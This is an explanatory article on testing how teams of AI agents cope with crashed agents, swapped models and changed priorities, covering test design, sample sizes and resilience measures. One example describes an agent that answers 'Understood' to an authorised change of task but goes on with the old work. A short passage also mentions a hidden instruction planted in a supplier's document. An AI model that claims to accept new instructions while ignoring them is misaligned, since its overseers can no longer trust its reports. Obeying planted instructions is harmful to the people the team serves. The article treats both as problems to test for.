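# Resilience of AI agent teams to lost agents, replaced models and changed priorities

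## What a team of AI agents is and what can disturb it

A team of AI agents is a group of programs, each built around a large language model, that work on one task and pass messages or files to each other. Such teams write software and review documents, and in 2026 one reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Jobs of this size take hours or days, and in that time a program can crash, a supplier can withdraw a model, or a regulator can issue a new rule. A team's resilience is, roughly, how well its work holds up when such things happen. The word covers several abilities, and a team can have one without the others.

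### What an agent is and what it holds

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about finding unapproved agents on company computers, distinguishes agents from chatbots this way: "A chatbot answers; an agent acts." An agent can act because it runs in a control loop. Software reads an action from the model's output, a tool carries it out (a web search, a database query, an edit to a file), and the result goes back to the model, which produces the next action. According to Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, which is written for business readers, the loop repeats until the task is complete or the agent reaches a stopping condition, such as a pause for human review.

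The field has no standard definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that even the leading companies differ, with OpenAI emphasizing how independently a system completes tasks and Anthropic emphasizing the model's control over its own process and tools. The disagreement matters little for resilience. It is enough to think of an agent as a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, so that it can act as well as answer.

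The information an agent accumulates while it runs matters much more. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's loop as three operations. At step t, the agent chooses an action from its history, a(t) = π(h(t)), where π is the decision rule that the language model supplies. The environment returns an observation, o(t). The agent then appends the pair (a(t), o(t)) to its history, which gives h(t+1). The history therefore contains everything the agent has found out since it started. If the process dies and a new one starts with the same model, instructions and tools, the history resets to h(0), the bare task description, and the replacement has to gather the information again unless the first agent saved its results.

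How much survives therefore depends on where it was kept. In the experimental teams in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), each agent has a model, a role, a set of tools, connections to certain other agents and sometimes an initial task. It also has a conversation with the model that no other agent can read. Agents share information only through messages or files in a shared directory. Instructions are easy to restore. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on agent memory, explains that the software running an agent loads rule files in full before the agent's loop begins, whereas ordinary files enter the model's view only when the agent opens them. A replacement will thus have the rules from the first step, but it may never read its predecessor's notes. Unfinished reasoning that nobody wrote down is lost. The team can also lose access to a database if only one agent holds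 the login, even though the others may know what to look up.

### Why several agents, and four ways to organise them

People combine agents mainly to work on several parts of a problem at once and to give each part its own instructions and tools. Anthropic reports that in its internal research, teams outperformed single agents by 90.2% on complex tasks with several independent lines of inquiry. The advantage depends on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with teams across 260 configurations, holding tools, prompts and computing budget equal. Team performance ranged from 80.8% better on financial reasoning that splits easily into parts to 70.0% worse on planning in which each step depends on the last. They attribute this to a "coordination tax". A single agent sees the whole history, while the members of a team see only what their colleagues compress into messages. This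 compression also affects resilience, because a team that loses an agent loses whatever that agent left out of its messages.

For example, five agents might prepare a company's annual report on its compliance with data-protection law. The work has five parts: listing the rules that apply, collecting the company's records, comparing them with the rules, writing the text and checking it.

One agent can act as coordinator, dividing the task and assigning the parts. It plans the report, gives the first four jobs to the other agents, passes results between them and checks the final text itself. Srinivasan and colleagues used a larger team of this shape, with one project manager and eight programmers who had no connections to one another.

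The five agents could also work in a fixed sequence. The rules agent finishes its list and hands it to the records agent, and so on down to the checker. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, studied a looser version in which only the order is fixed. Each agent sees the finished output of all the agents before it and decides for itself whether to contribute and what to contribute.

A debate settled by vote suits questions with a definite answer, such as whether the company's procedure for deleting customer data complies with the law. Each of the five agents answers alone, then reads the others' answers and revises its own over a few rounds. After the last round, a simple program picks the majority answer.

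In a shared workspace, a folder or database holds a task list, and each agent claims a task, does it and leaves the result for others to find. No one assigns the work. This arrangement may not suit current agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that they cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with a defined request and response, but struggle as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

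Working systems often mix these forms. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the team of one lead and 999 helpers behind the Fermat proof. The helpers took direction from the lead but also claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database.

### The team as a graph

Researchers usually draw a team as a directed graph, where each point is an agent and an arrow runs from each agent to any agent that receives its output. *ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of graph to define a debate. In the first round, every agent answers the question alone. In each later round, it forms a new answer from the previous answers of the agents whose arrows point to it. The arrangement of the arrows is the team's communication pattern, which most papers call its topology.

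The four versions of the compliance team differ in their number of arrows when drawn this way. The version with a coordinator has eight, four for assignments going out and four for results coming back. The assembly line has four, or ten if every agent sees the work of all its predecessors, as in Dochkina's version, although the order of work is the same. A debate in which every agent reads every other has twenty. The shared workspace has no direct arrows, since everything passes through the folder.

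A hub is an agent that unusually many others depend on for messages, plans, stored state or the final answer. The coordinator is the clearest example. The full debate has no hub because all five positions are alike. The assembly line is harder to judge because no agent has more than one arrow in and one out, but losing the middle agent cuts the team in two, and only the last agent holds the finished report. Counting arrows is therefore only one way to identify a hub. In the shared workspace, the agents depend most on the folder, which is not an agent, so a test that removes only agents would leave it in place.

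### Four disturbances

A disturbance is a change that comes from outside the team. Four kinds matter most here, and Dochkina applied several of them to one kind of team in an experiment from early 2026.

The simplest disturbance is the removal of an agent, which stops working and sends nothing more. The usual cause is a crash. When Martin and his colleagues ran teams of 100 agents on a single shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processor time ran out. In the compliance team, the records agent might crash after reading half of the company's incident log but before saving anything.

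The coordinator can crash in the same way. The four remaining agents keep their tools and drafts, but they lose the plan, the route for passing on results and the agent that was to check the text. Dochkina therefore calls the coordinator a single point of failure. The damage presumably also depends on timing. In the project-manager team of Srinivasan and colleagues, the manager splits the work into eight pieces and hands them over with instructions, so a crash after the handover should do less damage than a crash before it.

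Model substitution replaces the language model behind one or more agents while their roles stay the same. Providers withdraw old models and upgrade current ones, sometimes without changing the name; Dochkina warns that this could affect attempts to repeat her results. A switch can also happen in the middle of a job. According to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, when a safety filter flags a request to that model as possible misuse in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and handles the rest of the chat. The filter sometimes catches harmless requests, so an agent reading a log of security incidents could plausibly trigger a similar switch. Even a better model may not be a safe replacement, because it may interpret the agent's existing instructions differently. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns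 that the model behaves differently from its predecessors in a few ways, and it separately covers instructions written for earlier models.

The last kind of disturbance is a priority shift, an authorised change in the team's goals, rules or constraints during its work. Suppose a new regulation cuts the time for reporting a data breach from 72 hours to 24 when the compliance report is half finished. No agent or tool has failed, but the rules have changed. A requirement that applied all along but has only now been discovered is a different case, and *SWE-Shift* (2026), a test of coding agents in changing projects, puts it in a separate category from a revised goal. A hidden instruction in a supplier's document to skip a chapter is an attack because it is unauthorised, and a resilient team ignores it.

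### Silent agents and faulty agents

Removing an agent differs from having a faulty agent that stays in the team and produces wrong output, but the literature uses "failure" for both. Zhou and colleagues use "random agent failure" to mean that every agent has a certain probability of giving a random answer in each round. No agent stops responding, so their results are evidence about faulty agents and not about crashes.

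An agent that gives a wrong answer can harm a vote more than one that crashes. Suppose three of the five compliance agents have judged the deletion procedure correctly and two have not. If one of the three crashes, the vote is tied at two against two, and the team can at least see that something is wrong. If the same agent instead begins to give the wrong answer, the team reaches a false verdict by three votes to two and cannot tell from the count that there is a problem.

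The two also call for different detectors. A time limit will find an agent that has stopped answering, but not one that answers promptly and badly. *MeshHeal* (2026) calls this kind of hidden degradation "gray failure", a term from research on distributed computing, and other agents have to infer it from the quality of the work. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) compared detection of the two problems in teams that ran GPT-4.1 mini, a model from 2025, on programming tasks. An earlier design with special agents to challenge and inspect the others' work identified 86% of the affected agents when the disturbance garbled their outputs, but only 24% when it terminated them. The MA-Mesh design, which combines mutual review with a time limit, found all of the terminated agents and 82% of those with garbled output. The evidence comes from one small model on one type of task, but the earlier design's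 results are enough to show that a team can catch most garbled output and still miss most of the agents it has lost.

### Absorbing, recovering and adapting

Definitions of resilience tend to be broad. Zhou and colleagues define it as a system's ability to maintain its functionality under perturbation. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), which compares people with language models, starts from the ability to sustain "desirable functioning under change or disruption". These definitions cover at least three abilities.

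A team absorbs a disturbance if its performance drops only a little at first. It recovers if its performance returns to its earlier level, however far it fell. For example, a compliance team that absorbs a disturbance well but does not recover might drop from 90 correct findings in 100 to 85 and stay there. Another team might drop to 40 but recover to 90 two reports later. Which team is preferable depends on whether the company can tolerate one very bad report.

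*ProtocolBench* (2025) compared four technical standards for messages between agents by repeatedly crashing agents in a question-answering team. Recovery took about 8 seconds under all four standards, but teams kept between 81% and 99% of their earlier rate of finding answers, depending on the standard. Measuring only recovery time would have missed this difference. The rate is a loose sign that messages still get through, not a measure of correct answers, so these figures are weak evidence of the quality of the work.

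Adapting means changing what the team does because its goal has changed, and a priority shift requires it. For example, a team that never notices the new 24-hour rule will finish its report on schedule and score as well as ever on the old checklist. It will look perfect by the standards of absorbing and recovering, but the report will be wrong, and steadier behaviour makes this error more certain.

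An agent can receive a new priority and still not act on it. *When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents repairing a fictional water network. An authorised update changes their task to delivering bottled water, still without using a protected route. One agent replies "Understood" but continues the repair. The other also continues, because it is cut off from communication and never receives the update. They look the same from outside, but only the first had a chance to change course. If both eventually deliver the water, a record of final success won't show the wasted work. The ban on the protected route still applies after the update, so an agent that discarded all its earlier instructions would also fail.

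The compliance team has to do the same sorting. It can keep its list of past incidents, but it has to redo the comparison of response times with the legal limit and every paragraph that relies on it. A standing instruction to keep customers' names out of the report still applies. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes an agent system trained to work this way when a user changes priorities during a run. The system invalidates the affected tasks, notifies the agents still at work and keeps the results that remain valid. A fair test compares such a team with one that had the new rules from the beginning, rather than with an undisturbed run under the old rules.

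## Setting up a disturbance test

Engineers who run large online services often test them by deliberately introducing faults into a system that resembles the live one and checking whether it copes. Netflix pioneered this practice, called chaos engineering. Owotogbe (2025), in *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering*, proposed doing the same to teams of AI agents. The paper is a plan for doctoral work due to finish in December 2028 and has no results on agent teams. Lee and colleagues have since run such tests. They terminated agents at random, and in a separate trial they ran each agent in its own container on a cloud testbed while disrupting its processor, disk or network.

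Agent teams are harder to test than web servers. A team can fail a task even when nothing has disturbed it, and it may take different steps each time it runs. One bad result after a crash is therefore weak evidence that the crash caused it.

### Decide what the team must keep delivering

A usable pass mark for the compliance team might require its report to cover every applicable rule, link each finding to a company record and arrive by the deadline. "Finish the report" is too loose a goal, because the team could meet it with a report that leaves out half the incident log.

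How a test defines success can change its result. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, a study of more than 29,000 runs, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages inside agent teams. On some tasks, they counted a run as successful only if the evidence that reached the deciding agent supported the answer. In one run, the disruption removed three required pieces of evidence from a message, but the checking agent accepted the message and the final answer was still correct. The run counted as a failure, though it would have passed if they had checked only the answer. A company that has to show its evidence to a regulator needs the stricter test.

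### Show that the team can do the job undisturbed

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven open-source frameworks for agent teams and found failure rates between 41% and 86.7% without any disturbance. The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the frameworks, but they show why the undisturbed baseline needs to be measured first. A team that fails 86.7% of its tasks succeeds at about 13 in 100. A disturbance that ruined a quarter of those successes would lower the score by about three points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance in most tests.

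Newer baseline failure rates are mixed. Lee and colleagues ran undisturbed teams using GPT-4.1 mini. MetaGPT, a software-writing team, failed about 29% of tasks on programs with a graphical interface and 58% on web applications. On GAIA, a set of questions that require tools such as web search, four kinds of team failed between 67% and 76%. Stronger models may do much better, so a tester needs to measure a new baseline for the team and tasks being tested. If the undisturbed team completes every task, the tasks may be so easy that losing an agent would make no difference.

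### Fix the disturbance, its size and its timing

The tester should write down in advance which agents to disturb, how many, when and for how long. This prevents the tester from trying several crash times and reporting only the most flattering result. Xu (2026) did this in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, a study of crashes during agents' tool calls, specifying 44 comparisons per computer platform before the trials began.

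Events are better triggers for a disturbance than fixed times, because runs proceed at different speeds. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents at up to three points: after the first change to the source code, after the first test result, and after the first change that followed a failed test. For the compliance team, the disturbance could come after the records agent has read the incident log but before it has saved anything.

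The timing of a disturbance can determine whether a team succeeds. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues compared messages lost at different stages of website-administration tasks. Teams that worked in a chain or under a supervisor still succeeded in 35% to 76% of runs, depending on the model and the arrangement, when a tool's result went missing partway through, but in none when the final handoff of evidence was lost. The difference came from whether the team could get the information again. Of 110 runs with one model, 82 received a later copy of the missing kind of table, and 74 of those succeeded; the other 28 runs all failed. The study tested lost messages, but a crash probably also does less damage while the team can still redo the work.

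Some planned disturbances never happen because the run ends first. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues scheduled 16,200 faults in their main experiment, and 318 did not occur for this reason. They excluded those runs, which is reasonable for measuring what a fault does once it occurs. But runs that end early are not a random sample, so a test report should say how many were excluded.

### Choices that change the result

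If the test software removes an agent without announcing it, the team has to notice the loss as well as reorganise. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes teams that stalled when one agent fell behind. In one team of four, an agent reported for thirteen consecutive rounds that it was still blocked. The delayed agents were still running, but teammates of a removed agent face the same uncertainty about whether to keep waiting. Announcing the removal would end that uncertainty and make the team look more resilient than it would be in a real crash, unless the working system sends the same notice.

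A second choice is whether unfinished work survives. KC and Budathoki froze the files at 181 interruption points and gave successors either the files alone or the files with a record of the earlier agent's work. The full record cut the median number of steps (model actions plus tool results) by 57% to 59%, and shorter notes cut it by 20% to 46%. The share of tasks solved rose less, and less consistently. The experiment used three fairly small open-weight models, working one after another and not as a team.

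At 61 of the 181 interruption points in their data, the first agent had already solved the task, and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. At the 110 points where work remained, successors given only the files finished between 14% and 24% of tasks, compared with 34% to 46% across all points. Testers who ignore how much work was left can easily credit the successor with the first agent's success.

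Work outside the team's own files needs separate checks. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has paid an invoice but has not yet sent the receipt when another model takes over. Starting again would pay the invoice twice, while declaring the job done would leave the receipt unsent. To pass the test, the team must pay the invoice and send the receipt exactly once each.

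If a replacement takes over, the test measures the successor and the replacement system as well as the team. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) compares six models that continue the same unfinished work from fixed points, and finds that a good successor needs more than skill at locating evidence in the old record. The replacement system can also fail. Lee and colleagues assume that theirs stays available throughout, so their results don't cover a crash that takes out both an agent and the replacement system.

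The tester also has to decide whether anything carries over from one task to the next. Suppose the compliance team writes ten reports in a row and the records agent crashes during the fourth. If the software starts five new agents for every report, the fifth report should score as well as the third. A chart would show recovery within one task, but only because the software restarted the team. To test recovery, the tester has to make some of the damage persist, for example by keeping the records agent absent or giving its replacement incomplete files. The write-up should state what carries over, including conversation histories, shared files, stored memory and the list of team members.

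### Run matched episodes and controls

An episode is one run of the team on a task or a series of tasks. Each disturbed episode needs an undisturbed partner with the same task, models, instructions, tools and budget. The test software should also be the same. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used the same interception software in their undisturbed runs, where it passed messages on unchanged, so that any delay or error from the software itself would affect both kinds of run.

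Even two undisturbed runs will differ. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed one message by one second in ChatDev, a team of AI agents that writes software. Runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was under 7 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for much of the average. Some of those runs might have been slow without the delay. Comparing a second set of undisturbed runs with the first in the same way would show how much of the gap is ordinary variation.

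The second set also guards against counting chance failures as damage. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues measure damage only on tasks where the undisturbed partner succeeded, which sensibly excludes tasks that were beyond the team. But if a team has a 70% chance of success on every task, a repeat run with no fault will still fail on about 30% of the tasks it solved the first time.

Three further controls help explain a drop in the score. The scores below are invented examples that use the compliance team, with the records agent as the target.

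| Condition | Correct findings out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Five agents, undisturbed | 90 |
| Five agents, one crashes halfway and stays absent | 70 |
| Five agents, one stops halfway and the same agent restarts | 82 |
| Four agents from the outset | 84 |
| A single agent, undisturbed | 80 |

The crash lowers the score by 20 points. A team that never had a fifth agent scores only 6 points below the full team, so most of the loss comes from losing the agent midway rather than from having fewer agents. The restart lowers the score by 8 points even though the team ends with all its members. This drop matters for tests of model substitution because replacing a model usually also interrupts the agent. If a team with a new model scored 82 after the same interruption, it would match the restarted team, and there would be no sign that changing the model had done any harm.

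Comparing the team with a single agent shows whether the team is worth protecting. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites evidence that single agents with the same tools and retrieved information often match or beat teams at much lower cost. Lee and colleagues found that, without disturbances, a single agent scored 64% on difficult science questions and four kinds of team scored 62% to 68%. Their single agent scored zero under random termination because nothing restarted it. In practice, a simple program can restart a crashed agent, so a fair comparison would give the single agent one.

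### Record traces as well as outcomes

A trace is a timed record of what each agent did, including its messages, tool calls and calls to the model. Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool marks the injected fault in the trace, so a tester can compare a disturbed run with the matching undisturbed run and find where they diverge. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 traces from five agent systems, with matching fault-free runs, for testing how well diagnostic software finds the cause of a failure.

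Recording only outcomes would hide many of these causes. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, 21% of the failures with complete detection records gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share rose to 76% when the fault removed part of a message and left the rest readable.

The team's own log is not enough either, because a crash can leave it wrong. Xu kept a separate record on the system that the agent's actions changed. One version of the software blocked duplicate actions but did not check that system after a crash. Across 100 crashes just after an action had taken effect, this version never repeated the action, so a count of duplicates would have shown no errors, but the software could not establish in any of them whether the action had happened.

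### Choose the number of runs

Suppose a team succeeds in 70% of undisturbed runs, and the tester wants to detect a fall to 60%. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. For independent runs, the number needed in each condition is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 356

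Here 0.65 is the average of the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% level and 80% power. The test therefore needs about 712 runs in total. Larger effects take far fewer runs to detect, with a fall from 70% to 50% needing about 93 per condition.

Repeated runs of the same task are not independent. Running ten tasks 36 times each gives 360 runs, but they mostly measure how the team does on those ten tasks. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues ran each of 100 tasks three times per condition and calculated their margins of error by resampling whole tasks, so that three runs of one task did not count as three separate tasks.

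Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed because some tasks are hard and others easy, with or without the disturbance. If each task runs once in each condition, only the pairs with different results help show which condition is better. Suppose 15% of tasks succeed only without the disturbance and 5% succeed only with it. The difference is still ten points, but about 155 pairs are now enough, or 310 runs instead of 712. Pairing saves more runs when the paired results agree more often, and would save none if a team's success were unrelated to the task.

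Published tests vary widely in how often they repeat a run. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulty ones for each of 218 tasks, enough to estimate how much individual tasks vary. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses two trials on five tasks in each of four domains, or 40 runs per setting. Even if all 40 were independent, that is enough to reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall from 70% to about 40%.

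Small samples also leave wide margins of error. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave one agent a series of calculations, with faults meant to imitate those of a team. With ambiguous instructions, the agent succeeded in 30% of 30 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 47%. For small paired samples, the paper uses an exact test, which reverses the signs of the paired differences in every possible combination and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed one. Three pairs allow only eight combinations, so even if the disturbed run is worse all three times, a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.25, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

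Three repeated trials can still be useful when each covers a whole set of tasks, as in the work of Lee and colleagues. They show roughly how much the average varies between trials, and they can reveal a collapse, such as MetaGPT's fall from 71% to 7% under random termination. They are poor evidence for a difference of a few percentage points. Three successes on a single task are even weaker evidence, because a team with a 70% success rate will succeed three times in a row about a third of the time, and a team with a 60% rate about a fifth of the time.

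## Choosing measures of resilience

After matched runs with and without a disturbance, the tester has to describe the gap between the two sets of scores. One number is rarely enough, because absorbing a disturbance and recovering from it are separate abilities.

Engineers who study railways and power grids usually start from a performance curve, which plots how well a system works before, during and after a disruption. According to *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, most summaries of the curve describe its magnitude (how far performance falls, or how much of it returns), its duration, the area between the curve and the normal level, or its rate of change. The method also works for agent teams that work through a series of tasks, or through one long task with checkpoints that a tester can score. Rate of change is probably the least useful measure for agents, because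 a run may have only a few points for estimating a slope.

### Six measures and the questions they answer

The compliance team described earlier writes ten reports in a row and loses its records agent to a crash during the fourth. A replacement takes over with incomplete files. In this invented example, every report would have 90 correct findings out of 100 without the crash. With the crash, reports four to ten have 50, 60, 75, 85, 85, 85 and 85. In a real test, each score would be an average over many matched runs.

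In the table, P₀(t) is the undisturbed score on report t and P(t) is the disturbed score. The sums run from the report in which the crash happens to the last report, T.

| Measure | Formula | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained performance | ΣP(t) ÷ ΣP₀(t) | How much of its normal work did the team deliver? | 525 ÷ 630 = 0.83 |
| Deepest drop | largest value of P₀(t) − P(t) | How bad was the worst report? | 40 findings |
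| Recovery time | reports from the crash until P(t) ≥ P₀(t) − m | How soon did the work return to normal? | 3 reports, with m = 5 |
| Remaining shortfall | P₀(T) − P(T) | How much damage was left at the end? | 5 findings |
| Total loss | Σ[P₀(t) − P(t)] | How much work went missing altogether? | 105 findings |
| Worst case across agents | smallest retained performance when each agent is removed in turn | How bad is the most harmful single loss? | needs one curve per agent |

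Recovery time depends heavily on m, the margin within which the tester accepts the work as normal. On the same curve, the team recovers after three reports with a margin of five findings but never recovers with a margin of two. The tester should therefore choose the margin before the test and make it wider than the ordinary variation between undisturbed runs. It also helps to require that the score stay within the margin for, say, three reports in a row, so that one lucky report isn't counted as a recovery.

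Retained performance and total loss contain the same information if the window is fixed, since 1 − 105/630 = 0.83. The company needs the total loss to know that 105 findings are missing, while someone comparing teams with different workloads needs retained performance because it is a ratio.

### Three teams with the same average

The next table compares the team above, called "slow repair", with two other invented teams. All three lose 105 findings over the seven reports, so they have the same retained performance.

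| Team | Scores on reports 4 to 10 | Retained performance | Deepest drop | Recovery time | Remaining shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow repair | 50, 60, 75, 85, 85, 85, 85 | 0.83 | 40 | 3 reports | 5 |
| Steady loss | 75 on every report | 0.83 | 15 | never | 15 |
| Brief collapse | 0, 75, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 0.83 | 90 | 2 reports | 0 |

A company that can withdraw a bad report and submit it again would probably choose the brief collapse. If every report goes straight to a regulator, a report with no correct findings could be a disaster, so the steady loss might be safer. Any formula that merges the columns has to weight each one, and the right weights depend on who uses the reports. If testers publish the columns separately, readers can apply their own weights.

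*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) compares ten methods for controlling simulated household robots on 400 tasks. None was best on all three of its measures: the extra effort needed to recover from a disturbance, the stability of the robot's behaviour when conditions change slightly, and the most severe stress under which the robot still works acceptably. Modifying one planner to recover with less effort reduced that effort by 43%, but also lowered its completion score from 0.89 to 0.82. A different modification, meant to help under severe stress, raised completion from 0.83 to 0.92 but nearly tripled the recovery effort. The study tested simulated robots, not teams that lose members, but a single combined score would have hidden the same kind of trade-off.

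### Where the measurement starts and stops

The three invented teams look alike partly because the series stops at the tenth report. If each team wrote seven more reports at its final level, retained performance would be 0.89 for the team with the slow repair, 0.83 for the team with the steady loss and 0.92 for the team with the brief collapse.

Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, give the continuous version of total loss, which engineers call resilience loss:

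RL = ∫[P_R(t) − P(t)] dt

Here P_R(t) is the reference curve, the performance expected without a disruption. They also define overall resilience as the area under the actual curve divided by the area under the reference curve. Both integrals run from the start of the disruption to complete restoration, so each system has its own window. This can put fast recoveries at a disadvantage. With a margin of five findings, the slow repair has a window of three reports and scores 185 ÷ 270 = 0.69. The brief collapse recovers sooner and more fully, but it has a window of two reports and scores only 75 ÷ 180 = 0.42, because none of its good reports afterwards count. The steady loss has no score because its window never closes. Using the same window length for every team avoids both problems.

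Strzoda and her colleagues warn that when analysts draw the boundaries between stages by hand, the results depend on who draws them. They trained four machine-learning models to find the boundaries in simulated failures of wireless networks. On a scale that counts both misses and false alarms, all four models scored above 97% at recognising normal operation and the degraded stage. The best reached only 74% on the recovery stage, which the models mostly confused with the degraded stage. Recovery is likely to be at least as hard to detect in an agent team, which produces far fewer measurements per run than a network. A rule such as "within five findings for three reports in a row" is cruder than a trained model, but anyone can apply it the same way.

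### The worst case across agents

A performance curve describes one event. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024), a paper on how infrastructure researchers measure resilience, warns that conclusions from a single curve are specific to the event and the situation. The compliance team's curve for the loss of its records agent is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the team lost its coordinator.

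A tester can remove each agent in turn and score the team without it. Suppose the team scores 84, 82, 83 and 81 without one of its four ordinary members, but 10 without its coordinator. The average is 68, or 76% of the undisturbed score of 90, which looks like moderate damage, but the team retains only 11% in the worst case, when it loses the coordinator. In larger teams, a single critical agent affects the average even less. If removing any one of 19 agents in a team of 20 loses two findings, and removing the twentieth ruins the report, average retained performance is still 93%. A tester who removes only five of the 20, chosen at random, has a 75% chance of missing the critical one.

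A worst-case measure tends to make a team look less resilient than it is, because the lowest of many noisy measurements is usually too low. For example, if a team of 20 agents succeeds in 70% of runs whichever agent is missing, and evaluators test each removal in 40 runs, the lowest of the 20 measured success rates will be about 56% on average. One agent would then appear critical purely by chance. They can avoid this bias by using one set of runs to identify the worst removal and a fresh set to measure it.

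### The ResMAS measure

In the ResMAS paper, Zhou and colleagues measure performance against the severity of a disturbance instead of against time. For their faulty agents, p is the chance of a random answer in each round. F(p) is the team's accuracy at that error rate, and resilience is

R = (1/F(0)) × ∫F(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

Because the range of p has length 1, the integral is the average accuracy over all error rates. R is therefore retained performance averaged over every level of disturbance, from none to a team in which every agent always answers at random.

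Nobody can test infinitely many error rates, so they use six (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1) and join the results with straight lines. Each of the five strips under the line has a width of 0.2, and its area is 0.2 times the average of its two end values. The four inner values each belong to two strips and count in full, while the two outer values count half:

R ≈ [(F(0) + F(1)) ÷ 2 + F(0.2) + F(0.4) + F(0.6) + F(0.8)] ÷ [5 × F(0)]

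An invented comparison of two teams shows what the division by F(0) does.

| Error rate p | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Team B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Team A scores 2.71/4, or about 0.68, while team B scores a perfect 1 because its accuracy never changes. Yet team A is more accurate at the first four error rates, and with no errors it is right twice as often. Team B is more accurate only when at least four in five answers are random, and few people would keep a team running in that state. A team that always guessed at random would also score 1, since more random answers could not lower its accuracy.

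One example team that the paper gives its design model has an accuracy of 0.406 and a resilience of 0.812. If 0.406 is the accuracy without errors, the team averages about 0.33 across the error rates, which a reader could not tell from the resilience alone. Zhou and colleagues do plot accuracy beside resilience in one comparison. Anyone who uses R should at least report F(0) with it, and preferably all six accuracies, so that readers can look at the error rates they expect in practice. For example, team A keeps at least 95% of its accuracy at error rates between 0 and 0.2.

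### The cooperative resilience score

In *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024) present a score for groups whose welfare is measured by several indicators, such as how much of a shared resource remains and how equally the members divide it. For each indicator, they run the group without a disruption to get a baseline, R(t), and with one to get a performance curve, P(t). They mark when the disruption occurs (t_i), when performance is lowest (t_f) and when the group should have settled again (t_r).

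The failure profile, F, is the area under the performance curve between t_i and t_f, divided by the area under the baseline over the same period. The recovery profile, G, is the same ratio between t_f and t_r. A value of 1 means that the group did as well as its baseline, and a value above 1 means that it did better. If the clock starts at zero, the score for one indicator and one disruption is

J = [t_i + F × (t_f − t_i) + G × (t_r − t_f)] ÷ t_r

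J is a time-weighted average in which the period before the disruption counts as a perfect 1, so a late disruption lowers the score less than an early one. Suppose a group works at half its normal level from the disruption until step 100. J is 0.60 if the disruption comes at step 20 and 0.90 if it comes at step 80. Scores are therefore comparable only when the disruptions happen at the same point.

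For several disruptions in a row, the method combines two successive scores, J₁ and J₂, by multiplying their average by 1 + (J₂ − J₁) and limiting the result to the range from 0 to 1. The combined score can therefore fall outside the range of the two scores: a group that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets 0.84, while a group that scores 0.8 and then 0.6 gets 0.56. The adjustment is deliberate, because the paper's definition of resilience includes learning from earlier disruptions. The researchers use it to explain why one group trained by reinforcement learning scored higher after three mild disruptions than after two. But their curves average only five episodes, so chance could also explain the difference.

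The last step combines the K indicators with a harmonic mean, K ÷ (1/J₁ + … + 1/J_K), where each J is now the score of one indicator. A single low score pulls this mean down sharply. Four indicators at 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a harmonic mean of 0.30. A very low score on one indicator is therefore harder to hide, though readers still need the separate scores to see which indicator it was.

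The 2024 formulas are the better starting point for calculating the score. Two later papers, *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* and *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026), print each profile as the integral of P(t)/R(t), without dividing by the length of the period. Taken literally, their formulas would give a group that matched its baseline exactly a score of about 40 instead of 1, if the disruption came at step 20, the low point at step 40 and the end at step 100. The first of these papers reports scores on the intended scale, so its calculations presumably included the division.

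### People and language models in the same test

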